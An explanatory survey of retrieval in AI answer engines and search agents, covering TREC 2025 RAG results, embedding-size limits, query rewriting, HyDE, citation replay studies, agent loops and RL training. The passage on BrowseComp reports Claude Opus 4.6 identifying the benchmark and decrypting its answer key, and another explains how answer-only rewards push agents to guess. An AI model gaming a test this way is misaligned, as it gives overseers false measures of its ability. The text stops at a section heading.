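The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives competing groups the same collection of documents and questions. Its 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation graded written answers and their citations, and a separate retrieval task tested only the ranking of passages. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that twelve groups submitted 46 sets of results, known as runs. The questions were two or three sentences long and covered several points. One was about athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business in sport, and how equipment and training affect athletes and the popularity of different sports.

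Human assessors judged passages for 22 of the 105 questions. They gave 0 to an irrelevant passage, 1 to one that was only generally related, 2 to one that covered a single part of the question, 3 for two or three parts and 4 for four or more. The main measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first 30 results (nDCG@30), rewards a system for placing the best passages near the top:

DCG@30 = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 30

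nDCG@30 = DCG@30 / (DCG@30 of the best possible ranking)

Here relᵢ is the grade of the passage in position i. If a system returned three passages, with grades 2, 0 and 4, its DCG would be 2/1 + 0 + 4/2 = 4. The best order (4, 2, 0) would give 5.26, so the nDCG would be 4/5.26, or 0.76. In the real test, the best possible ranking also includes relevant passages that the system missed.

The organizers ran the first five systems in this table themselves. Recall@100 is the share of known relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results.

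| System | nDCG@30 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Embedding model (Arctic-Embed-L) | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| SPLADE-v3 and Arctic-Embed-L, fused | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| The same, reranked by the language model RankQwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Best submitted run (UTokyo) | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The largest gains come from replacing BM25. However, another group's run, listed as using only traditional methods, scored 0.49, about the same as the embedding model. BM25's low score may therefore be partly due to the long, conversational questions, which contain many words that a useful passage doesn't need to match. In the Octen experiments described earlier, by contrast, BM25 slightly outperformed embeddings on new queries for rarely visited pages.

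Fusion raised the organizers' nDCG@30 by only 0.005, too little to be meaningful with 22 questions, but it did find more relevant passages among the first 100. Results from other groups suggest that the choice of retrievers matters more than whether they are fused. Judging by the names of its runs, one group scored 0.53 when it fused ColBERT with a small embedding model, but 0.40 with BM25 instead. Another group's four fused runs all scored below plain BM25.

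Reranking added 0.045. The overview describes the reranker as working on the top 1,000 candidates, but Recall@100 is the same to four decimal places before and after reranking, which suggests that the reranker mostly moved good passages up within the first 100. A reranker does not always help. A group called hltcoe-rerank scored 0.646 with a fusion of first-stage retrievers, the same as the organizers' reranked list. Three of the group's four runs with rerankers scored lower, and two of those scored only 0.54.

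The three best runs all used a language model to generate text during retrieval, but other runs of this type scored as low as 0.38. Assessors judged passages from only the three highest-priority runs of each group, so lower-priority runs may have found good passages that nobody graded. The broad order of BM25, embeddings, SPLADE and reranking is more trustworthy than small gaps between neighboring runs.

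Even the best run found less than a quarter of the relevant passages in its first 100 results. Some questions probably had far more than 100 relevant passages, and a 400-word answer doesn't need them all. An engine that has to find every relevant document would need a much longer list.

### Does the size of an embedding limit what an engine can find?

Embeddings might miss some relevant documents no matter how they are trained. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many numbers an embedding needs for an engine to be able to return every possible set of k documents from a collection of n.

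They give each document an embedding of length 1 with d numbers, and do the same for queries. For every set of k documents, some query must score all k above every other document by at least 2γ, a safety margin against small errors. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is a packing argument. Any two different sets each contain a document that the other lacks, and their two queries must rank those two documents in opposite orders. With the required margin, this is possible only if the queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it can't hold more queries than that.

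With γ at 0.1, the minimum sizes are:

| Documents in the collection | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Most web-scale engines use embeddings of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The minimum is therefore no obstacle for sets of 10 pages. It is an obstacle for sets of 1,000 only if users might ask for every possible set, but most combinations of 1,000 pages have nothing in common that anyone would search for.

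Weller and colleagues also tested the limit experimentally. They left out the language model and adjusted the query and document embeddings directly, using a contrastive loss, until each query returned its own pair of documents. They then added documents until this failed. Extending the resulting curve to larger embeddings gave a limit of about 4 million documents for embeddings of 1,024 numbers and 250 million for 4,096, far fewer than the web contains.

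Their third piece of evidence is LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 invented personal profiles that list what each person likes. It has 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?", each correctly answered by two profiles. The correct profiles all belong to a group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20 percent of the correct profiles in their first 100 results. BM25 found almost all of them, and a ColBERT-style model scored in between.

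Even when the collection held only the 46 relevant profiles, the best embedding model put fewer than 60 percent of the correct profiles in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly. The text was therefore easy to understand but hard to find by embedding. BM25's success depended on exact wording. When the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for the embedding model Qwen3.

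#### The reply

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, pointed out that five numbers per embedding are enough to represent LIMIT. If no query has more than k relevant documents, 2k + 1 numbers always suffice, however large the collection is. This works because the documents can be placed at different points t on a line. For any k of them, some polynomial of degree 2k is positive at those points and negative at all the others, since it has to change sign at most twice for each chosen document. The query embedding is the list of the polynomial's 2k + 1 coefficients, and the document embedding is the list 1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ. Their inner product is the value of the polynomial at t.

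This construction doesn't take the safety margin into account. For 46 documents and k = 2, a formula in Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, guarantees a margin of only about one hundred-millionth, so a tiny rounding error could change the ranking. Their main result is that, for queries with k relevant documents among n, the widest margin that can be guaranteed in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), and embeddings can nearly reach it with a size proportional to k · log n. Going from a million documents to a billion increases log n by only 50%. They also prove that a much smaller size can't achieve such a margin when every set of k documents must be retrievable. The result doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether 1,000 numbers per embedding are enough for a given collection.

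Bangachev and colleagues then repeated the experiment with freely adjustable embeddings. The contrastive loss produced the same pattern as before, but with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, embeddings of about five numbers worked almost regardless of how many documents there were. So the supposed limits of 4 million and 250 million documents came from the training method. Neither experiment used real text, though, so a better loss might not help an encoder that has to handle new questions.

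#### What survives

The packing bound is valid, but it doesn't explain why embedding models fail on LIMIT. A more likely cause is that encoders don't learn a rule that carries over to new queries. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested this on 20 datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026). They fixed the document embeddings and used the right answers to calculate a good query embedding for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these query embeddings found at least 95 percent of the relevant documents. Real query encoders rarely found more than half, even after further training on similar questions.

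The comparison favors the ideal queries, since no real encoder knows the answers in advance. But the gap between training and test questions supports the same conclusion. On BRIGHT, a set of tasks that require reasoning, a trained Qwen3 encoder found 98 percent of the relevant documents for its training questions and 25 percent for new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training questions perfectly but found 7 percent for new ones, while a ColBERT-style model found 99.8 percent. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training method might do better. With further training, S and colleagues raised an embedding model's recall in the first 10 results on LIMIT from about 1 to 40 percent, but its recall on ordinary web questions fell by more than 40 percent. Multi-vector models' recall rose from 40 to 98 percent on LIMIT and fell by only about 1 percent on the web questions.

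Embedding size can still be a barrier when a query combines several conditions and matches many documents, such as a search for a shirt that is red or blue, cotton or linen, and short-sleeved or sleeveless. Agarwal and colleagues constructed a family of such queries for which the size of a single embedding must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. This doesn't contradict the 2k + 1 result, because k, the number of matching documents, can be very large here. A multi-vector query can use one embedding for each condition. The score combines each embedding's best match among the product's attributes, and it reaches its maximum only if every condition has a match.

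ANDOR is a shopping test based on this idea, with 50,000 products. Multi-vector models scored between 2 and 10 times as high as single-vector models before further training, and about twice as high afterwards. The gap also appeared within Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both kinds of embeddings and had the same training for each.

An engine can partly make up for weak embeddings by passing more candidates to the reranker. But when Wikum and colleagues let single-vector models return 100 documents per question, their average recall on each group of datasets was still lower than the ideal queries achieved with far fewer documents.

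## How a question becomes searches, and which results are read

In an answer engine, a language model usually writes the retriever's query. If that query is for the wrong thing, ranking the results well helps little.

### Deciding whether to search

When a developer connects a Gemini model to Google Search, the model first judges whether a search could improve its answer and, if so, writes one or more queries, according to Google's documentation. For earlier models, Google Cloud scored each prompt from 0 to 1, with higher scores for prompts whose answers depended on recent facts from the web. ChatGPT may also search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can tell it to search.

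Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested how well commercial models decide when to search. Half of their 400 multiple-choice questions were about widely known facts. The other half were about details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions and only 1 percent of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on 20 percent of the news questions. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39, but it did not use its search tool on 152 questions, and for 90 of those it chose the option "not enough information".

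Wording also affected the decision to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran a search for 98 to 99 percent of the news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", but for only 77 to 82 percent of the others. A question like "Is the library open Sunday?" needs current information but contains no such hint. The exact rates depend on the set-up. Most of the models were instructed to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a programming error. The test covered five models but produced usable search records for only three.

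Searching too readily can lead models to answer questions they should decline, and it uses more computation. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. One was "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. On the others, the models correctly declined to answer in about 48 percent of cases, down from 54 percent. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. The increase in computation was more general, with the amount used per correct response roughly doubling.

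### Rewriting the question

In a conversation, the latest message often makes little sense alone. Someone who has just asked about the Millbrook public library's Sunday hours might type "and on Monday?", which is useless as a query. The engine therefore uses a model to rewrite the message as a standalone query, such as "Millbrook public library Monday opening hours".

Developers try to stop the model from adding anything when it rewrites the user's message. The prompt in *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations, instructs the model to change as little as possible, and to change nothing if the message is already clear. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a research competition, allows the model to use earlier messages only to resolve references and ambiguities, and forbids new facts. A rewrite can still drop a word that mattered. Another entry, *Sifei at SemEval-2026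 Task 8* (2026), joined the user's last message to the rewrite and searched with both, which worked better than either alone.

Consumer products also use information about the user to write searches. In an example from OpenAI, a request for good restaurants nearby becomes "top restaurants San Francisco" if the user's internet address points to that area. If ChatGPT has saved that the user is vegan, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" instead. This helps when the information is right, but a virtual private network can make the user appear to be in another city, and a saved preference may be years old.

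### Query fan-out

Google uses the term "query fan-out" for a set of related queries that a model writes for one question and runs at the same time. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", it gives these possible queries:

- "best herbicides for lawns"
- "remove weeds without chemicals"
- "how to prevent weeds in lawn"

The user did not say whether chemicals were acceptable, so the first two queries cover both possibilities. The third goes slightly beyond the question. Each search can find pages that the original wording would have missed. The engine then merges the results, for instance with reciprocal rank fusion.

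Many questions don't need to be split into several searches. In *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026), a prompt tells the model to label each question simple, broad or comparative, and to split it only if it covers separate aspects that need separate searches. Each sub-query must make sense on its own. Robby Stein of Google told Fast Company Middle East that AI Mode generates "potentially dozens of queries" from one question. Google charges developers for each query that a Gemini 3 model runs, so extra queries cost them more. A search agent, by contrast, reads some results before it writes its next query.

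### Searching with an invented answer

A question can look quite different from the passage that answers it. "When can I visit the library on Sunday?" has little in common with a table of opening hours, and an encoder may give the two very different embeddings. In *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed searching with a made-up answer. Their method, HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), has a language model write a passage that answers the question, then looks for real passages with similar embeddings. The invented passage might say that the library opens from one to five on Sundays. The hours may be wrong, but the text resembles a real page about opening hours, and the engine uses it only for searching.

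With N invented passages d₁ to d_N, the search embedding is the average

v = [f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / (N + 1)

where q is the question and f is the encoder. Including f(q) keeps the search from drifting too far from what the user asked.

Gao and colleagues paired a GPT-3 model with Contriever, an encoder that had not been trained on pairs of queries and relevant passages. On a standard set of web questions, HyDE raised nDCG over the first ten results from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100, compared with 50.6 for BM25. Training the encoder on query-passage pairs, without HyDE, raised the score to 62.1. Adding HyDE to the trained encoder raised it further to 67.4 with the GPT-3 model, but lowered it to 60.2 with a much smaller language model. Most embedding retrievers are now trained on such pairs, so they stand to gain less from HyDE than the rise from 44.5 to 61.3 suggests.

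Some of these gains may come from what the language model already knows. If it knows the answer, its "hypothetical" passage may repeat the text the engine is supposed to find. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, using seven language models and three sets of fact-checking claims. On claims checked against Wikipedia, HyDE with GPT-4o-mini raised the share of relevant evidence in the first five results from 26.8 percent with a plain query to 37.3 percent. For 83.5 percent of the claims, the hypothetical passage contained a sentence that followed from the real evidence. The share of relevant evidence was 40.0 percent for those claims and 23.4 percent for the rest, which is below the plain-query average of 26.8 percent.

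This comparison doesn't establish that HyDE is harmful whenever the model lacks the fact, because the figure for plain queries covers all the claims, and claims that a model knows nothing about are probably harder for any retriever. The experiment does show that HyDE's success on a benchmark depends a good deal on what the model has memorized, which is least useful for the new or obscure facts that people most need to look up.

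*AstroGenesis* (2026) reports no significant overall gain from using HyDE in a research assistant for astrophysics. HyDE made the ranking worse when the user wanted one particular paper, but it helped collect candidates when several papers were relevant. The developers plan to use the text HyDE invents to collect candidates and the original question for the final ranking.

### Replaying the searches of production engines

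Researchers could inspect the systems used in the HyDE experiments, but ChatGPT users see only an answer and some links, not the full list of pages behind the answer. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) reconstructed much of the process that users don't see.

The study sent the same questions to the APIs of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity once a day for 90 days, from June to September 2026, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. The main set had 651 questions about home internet service in the United States, a market with a few large brands. A second set had 55 questions about software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms prepare proposals, a market of small and little-known vendors.

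They then replayed the 651 internet questions 13 times, ending on 7 October. The interface returned the search queries for both ChatGPT and Gemini. For ChatGPT, it also returned a ranked list of every page the search found, but for Gemini it returned only the pages used in the answer. They could not replay the questions on Perplexity. The replay seems to represent the earlier answers fairly. Of the pages ChatGPT cited in the replay, 59 percent had also been cited in the last two weeks of the collection, only slightly below the 65 percent overlap within the collection itself.

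The replay used two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the consumer apps may behave differently. *Initial Research*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, counted an average of 10.7 queries per prompt for Gemini 3, while the small Gemini model in the replay wrote about three. Chen and Koudas also run the monitoring platform that gathered the answers, and they used commercial questions written for its clients, not a sample of what people ask.

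#### What the engines searched for

ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question. They looked like strings of keywords and kept 43 percent of the words in the question. It added the current year to 23 percent of its queries and a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28 percent. Gemini wrote fuller questions that stayed closer to the user's wording, and added a year to only 2 percent and a brand to 5 percent. Suppose that someone asks "Which home internet is most reliable for remote work?" Invented queries in the two styles might be:

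| ChatGPT's style | Gemini's style |
|---|---|
| most reliable home internet remote work 2026 | Which type of home internet has the fewest outages? |
| fiber vs cable outage rates | Is fiber more reliable than cable for video calls? |
| Verizon Fios reliability | What internet speed do you need to work from home? |
| upload speed video calls requirements | |

Both engines wrote new queries every time. When ChatGPT received the same question twice on one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by only 2.7 percent. This figure overstates the change, because differently worded queries can mean the same thing, but the cited pages also overlapped by only 15 percent. A user who repeats a question may therefore get an answer based mostly on different sources.

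The pages also differed greatly from those in ordinary search results. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97 percent did not appear in Google's top 50 for any query behind the answer, and 99 percent did not appear in Bing's top 30. About half came from websites that had other pages in Google's top 50. Even for Gemini, which searches through Google, 93 percent of the cited pages were absent from Google's top 50. Google states that AI Overviews and AI Mode rely on its core ranking systems to retrieve pages. The replay doesn't refute that, because it tested a Gemini model through a developers' interface rather than either of those products. But it does show that answers "grounded in Google Search" can draw on pages other than those a person would see in the results.

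#### From 26 pages to three

On average, ChatGPT's search returned 26 pages per question, and the answer cited three. All 22,315 cited addresses were among the retrieved pages, so ChatGPT did not make up links from memory. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages its search ranked first, 12.2 percent of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5 percent of those ranked 11 to 20.

A page's position in the list of results predicted whether ChatGPT would cite it far better than anything on the page did. Adding the page's features and its similarity to the question and the search queries improved the prediction only modestly. Among pages with the same rank, ChatGPT more often cited shorter pages and those on the brands' own websites. It often retrieved Reddit threads but seldom cited them.

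Chen and Koudas also asked why some pages on a website collect more citations than others. The replay records of how often a page was retrieved, and how often it reached the top five, explained 32 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations. Fourteen features of the page, such as its length and how well its title matched the questions, explained 2.8 percent. Retrieval was bound to explain some of the variation, since an engine can't cite a page it hasn't found. Still, shuffling the replay records among the pages of each website reduced the 32 percent to almost nothing, so the result reflects which pages the engine found.

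Content did have some effect on citations. Among pages on the same website, those with a paragraph that closely matched one of the questions were cited more often, by 15.5 percent for each standard deviation of similarity. Blocks of frequently asked questions, which consultants often recommend to publishers, made no significant difference within a website. They seemed to help only when the researchers compared different websites, because popular sites use them more.

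The main results for ChatGPT were similar in the niche market, except where they depended on the model's familiarity with the brands:

| Result for ChatGPT | Home internet | Niche software |
|---|---|---|
| Pages ranked first that it cited | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Pages ranked 11 to 20 that it cited | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Retrieved pages missing from Google's top 50 | 97% | 99% |
| Variation explained by retrieval | 32% | 30% |
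| Variation explained by page features | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Queries with a brand the user had not named | 28% | 3% |

With only 629 pages in the niche comparison, the gap between 30 and 10 percent is not statistically significant.

#### How model memory enters

Chen and Koudas had the models recommend brands and websites for each question from memory, without search. When ChatGPT's model had recommended a brand this way, it included that brand in its searches in 67 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for other brands. A search for "Verizon Fios reliability" will find pages about Verizon, so a brand the model recommends from memory has an advantage before the engine retrieves anything.

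At the same rank, websites that the model would recommend from memory also had 1.6 times the odds of being cited compared with other websites. These are associations, and part of the difference could arise because well-known companies tend to have more pages and more coverage.

In 46 percent of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the pages it cited named the brand either. Some of these names could have come from the roughly 23 pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite, so the figure doesn't directly measure recall from memory. But with equal support from cited pages, a brand that the model would recommend from memory had 5.8 times the odds of a mention, which suggests that memory supplied many of the names. In either case, the links don't show users why the brand was mentioned.

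ChatGPT's model named each vendor in the niche market from memory for only 2 to 16 percent of the questions, compared with 61 to 72 percent for the large internet providers. If a cited third-party page named a niche vendor, the odds that the answer would name it rose about 40-fold, compared with about fourfold for the internet providers.

#### Changing only the order or the names

The replay can't separate a source's quality from its place in the list, since better sources tend to rank higher. Chen and Koudas therefore gave the models fixed sources, without search, and changed one thing at a time.

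In one test, ChatGPT's and Gemini's models were given eight real sources for each of 100 questions, with the order rotated so that each source appeared once in every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source 60 percent of the time when it came first and 43 percent when it came last. Gemini's model cited it 57 to 59 percent of the time, whatever its position. Part of the steep drop in ChatGPT's citations from rank 1 to rank 20 therefore comes from reading order. The original ranking still predicted citations when the order was random, so the rest of the drop probably reflects real differences between the sources.

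In a second experiment, the models picked the best three of five products from factual profiles of similar length, each with an excerpt from a third-party page. The researchers hid or revealed the brand names and left everything else the same. Revealing the names changed how often a product reached the top three, and the change was larger than the one from repeating the same prompt, by a factor of 2.1 for ChatGPT's model and 3.3 for Gemini's. The names of the excerpts' publishers mattered much less. With ChatGPT's model, the cable company Spectrum reached the top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was visible, while Google Fiber reached it 12 points more often. The models could sometimes identify the large providers from the facts alone, so the experiment would, if anything, underestimate the effect of names.

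A name can be informative, and it may be sensible to rank a cable company lower on a question about fiber. So the researchers also assigned the names at random and told the models that the names meant nothing. ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three 80 percent of the time under one name and 39 percent under another. For Gemini's model, the largest gap was 18 percentage points.

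A third set of tests compared the rankings that ChatGPT's model gave when it received the same request twice. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.75 when the model read fixed profiles, 0.56 when it searched for its own evidence and 0.51 when it relied on memory. For the niche vendors, agreement was 0.36 from memory and 0.59 with search.

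## Agents that search in several rounds

Query fan-out fails when the wording of one search depends on the results of another. For example, to find out where an unidentified singer trained, an engine may first have to work out the singer's home town and then use it to identify the singer. A search agent can take these steps one after the other.

### The loop

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, describe a search agent as a loop around a language model. In slightly simplified notation, round t looks like this:

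τₜ, aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + (τₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

- Hₜ is the state after round t: the question, the instructions, and everything the agent has done and read so far.
- π is the language model, which produces its next output from the current state.
- τₜ is the reasoning that the model writes before it acts.
- aₜ is the action. Typical actions are to search, open a page, find a phrase in an open page, or answer.
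- oₜ is the observation, the text that the software returns after carrying out the action.

As a procedure, the loop has four steps:

1. The software puts the question and a description of the tools in the context window.
2. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an action.
3. If the action is an answer, the loop ends. Otherwise the software carries out the action and adds the result to the context window.
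4. If the window is nearly full, the software shortens the history. If the time or money has run out, it tells the model to answer now. The loop then returns to step 2.

The model usually decides when it has enough evidence, and the outer limit keeps it from searching forever. Hsu and colleagues gave their agent, Pi-Serini, 300 seconds per question. After 210 seconds, the software blocks the search tools and tells the model to give its best answer. Raising the limit to an hour increased accuracy on 100 questions only from 82 to 83 percent, so lack of time did not cause most of the failures.

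### One question through the loop

One of the questions given to Pi-Serini asks for the school mentioned in an interview from November 2019. The person interviewed is an artist who called their own style "eclectic" and social media "dangerous". The artist grew up in a town that had about 114,000 people in 2019 and whose name has had its present spelling since about 1316. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 made 15 searches:

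| Searches | What the model looked for | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The quoted words, in various combinations | No useful lead |
| 8–9 | The same words plus Warrington, a town it had guessed | No useful lead, so it dropped Warrington |
| 10 | A town with 114,000 people and a spelling from 1316 | Crawley |
| 11–12 | The quoted words plus Crawley | No interview yet |
| 13–14 | Vinegar Strokes, a performer it had guessed | A wrong lead, which it dropped |
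| 15 | Dani Sylvia, a songwriter from Crawley, plus the quoted words | The right artist |

No single query could have done this, because neither "Crawley" nor "Dani Sylvia" appears in the question. The model also guessed wrongly twice, but recovered each time by going back to the original clues.

### What stays in the context window

Each result normally stays in the context window for the rest of the session, and the model has to process the whole history again in every round. If each of 20 rounds adds 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the final history is 60,000 tokens, but the model has processed 630,000 in total. Companies that run models reduce this work by storing the computation for the unchanged part of the history. In the price list that Hsu and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 per million new input tokens and $0.25 per million stored ones, so the 20 rounds would cost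 about $0.29 instead of $1.58. In tests of Pi-Serini with GPT-5.4, between 82 and 90 percent of the tokens came from storage. If software rewrites an early part of the history, the discount no longer applies to anything after the change.

Still, the window eventually fills up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, compared five ways of dealing with this, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano and 100 questions:

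| What the software does | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 72% | $0.072 |
| Cuts each result to 50,000 characters | 75% | $0.072 |
| Cuts each result to 20,000 characters | 69% | $0.059 |
| Also clears old results, keeping the last 12 rounds | 77% | $0.111 |
| Also replaces the cleared history with a summary if space is still short | 73% | $0.102 |

With only 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But the table shows no sign that keeping more text leads to better answers. The mildest cut left the most relevant documents in the context window at the end, yet it was not the most accurate.

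If a summary leaves out why an earlier lead failed, the agent may follow that lead again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes another approach, which the company introduced in its coding tool Codex. The model keeps notes when it moves to a new context window and can search its earlier windows for details that the notes left out.

Deep research products run the loop for longer on a larger task. Google introduced one in December 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. The user asks for a report, and the agent may ask clarifying questions or propose a plan. It then searches and reads for several minutes, sometimes half an hour, and writes several pages with citations. Some designs divide the plan among several agents, each with its own context window, and a lead agent combines their findings. Companies also sell the loop for use on private documents. Mistral's *Introducing Agentic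 Search* (2026) offers it for searching and checking a firm's own files.

### How developers train search agents

OpenAI trained WebGPT, its 2021 browsing model, mainly on data from people. They used the model's text-only browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and WebGPT was trained to imitate their commands. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, which OpenAI used to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those written by the people who had used the browser 56 percent of the time.

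Demonstrations are expensive, and they show the model only the search strategies that people happened to use. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues published in 2025, learned by trial and error instead. The model searched a copy of Wikipedia in as many rounds as it chose, up to a limit, and received a reward if its final answer matched the reference answer. Training maximizes

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

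- x is a question and y is a whole session, including the reasoning, the queries, the retrieved text and the answer.
- r(x, y) is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- E is the average over questions and sessions.
- π_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its parameters.
- π_ref is the model before this training. The KL term measures how far the two have moved apart, and β sets the penalty for that distance, which keeps the model from losing its general abilities.

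Leaving out the KL penalty and some details that keep each step small, training changes the parameters in the direction

Σₜ mₜ · Aₜ · ∇ ln π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and Aₜ is the advantage, which is positive if the session went better than expected and negative if it went worse. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in the future. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the search engine.

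The mask is necessary because the model didn't write the retrieved text. Without it, a successful session would train the model to reproduce the Wikipedia passages it had read, and a failed session would train it to avoid their wording, neither of which teaches it to search. If the model writes 200 tokens in a session and reads 1,500, 88 percent of the terms in the unmasked sum come from text it didn't write. In Search-R1's experiments, masking raised the average accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from about 34 to 43 percent.

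#### What a reward for the final answer does not teach

Suppose a model tries one question four times and gets it right twice. In a simple version of the method, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, so it is +0.5 for every token in the successful sessions and −0.5 for every token in the others. Training therefore makes pointless searches more likely if they occur in a successful session, and it makes an excellent query less likely when the session failed because the model misread the result. Over many sessions these errors partly cancel out, but learning is slow. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

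The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether it comes from memory or from a page, so the model has no incentive to make sure that its sources support what it writes. It also has no incentive to search less, since twenty searches get the same reward as two. Abstaining gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a search agent has the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary benchmarks. The reward also can't be applied directly to a long report, which has no single reference answer to match.

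Training on the live web is also slow and expensive, since one session can require hundreds of searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the web with local collections. A research agent wrote questions based on each collection and ways to check the answers, and the researchers added web pages an agent would be likely to look for. Waiting time for search results fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds per session, and search costs fell from $4,548 to $17.52. Agents trained this way did as well as those trained with live search. One with only 4 billion parameters beat the other open deep research agents on nine of ten benchmarks.

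### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

The best-known test of search agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions resemble the one about the artist from Crawley. The question writers started from a fact and described it through several vague clues, so that the answer is hard to find but easy to check. Human testers gave up on about 71 percent of the questions after two hours of searching. GPT-4o with a browsing tool answered 1.9 percent correctly, and the model behind OpenAI's deep research product answered 51.5 percent correctly.

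By September 2026, leading models had almost solved the test. OpenAI listed scores of 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5, 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4 for Claude Fable 5. The top three are too close to rank. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 search turns. The model scored 89.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 86.2 to 91.3.

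The set-up around the model can matter more than such gaps. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3 percent as a single agent and 88.5 percent with several agents.

When a test runs on the live web, its answers can also leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where an agent's searches can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. A score obtained either way doesn't measure whether the agent can follow the clues.

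BrowseComp-Plus avoids much of this by moving 830 of the questions to a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The collection contains supporting documents that people verified and many misleading ones that resemble them. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, which an agent needs to work out the answer, and 2.9 gold documents, which contain the answer itself.

On the live web, a wrong answer could mean that the search engine missed the page, that the page had changed or that the model misread it. With a fixed collection, every system searches the same documents, and researchers can keep the model and replace the retriever, or the reverse. They can also check whether a search returned the verified documents, which separates retrieval failures from reading failures. The drawback is that a collection of 100,000 documents that is certain to contain the answer is far easier to search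 than the web.

### Which retriever does an agent need?

In the first results on BrowseComp-Plus, embedding search outperformed BM25. GPT-5 answered 73.0 percent of questions correctly when it searched with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compared with 58.3 percent with a standard BM25 set-up.

#### The case for BM25

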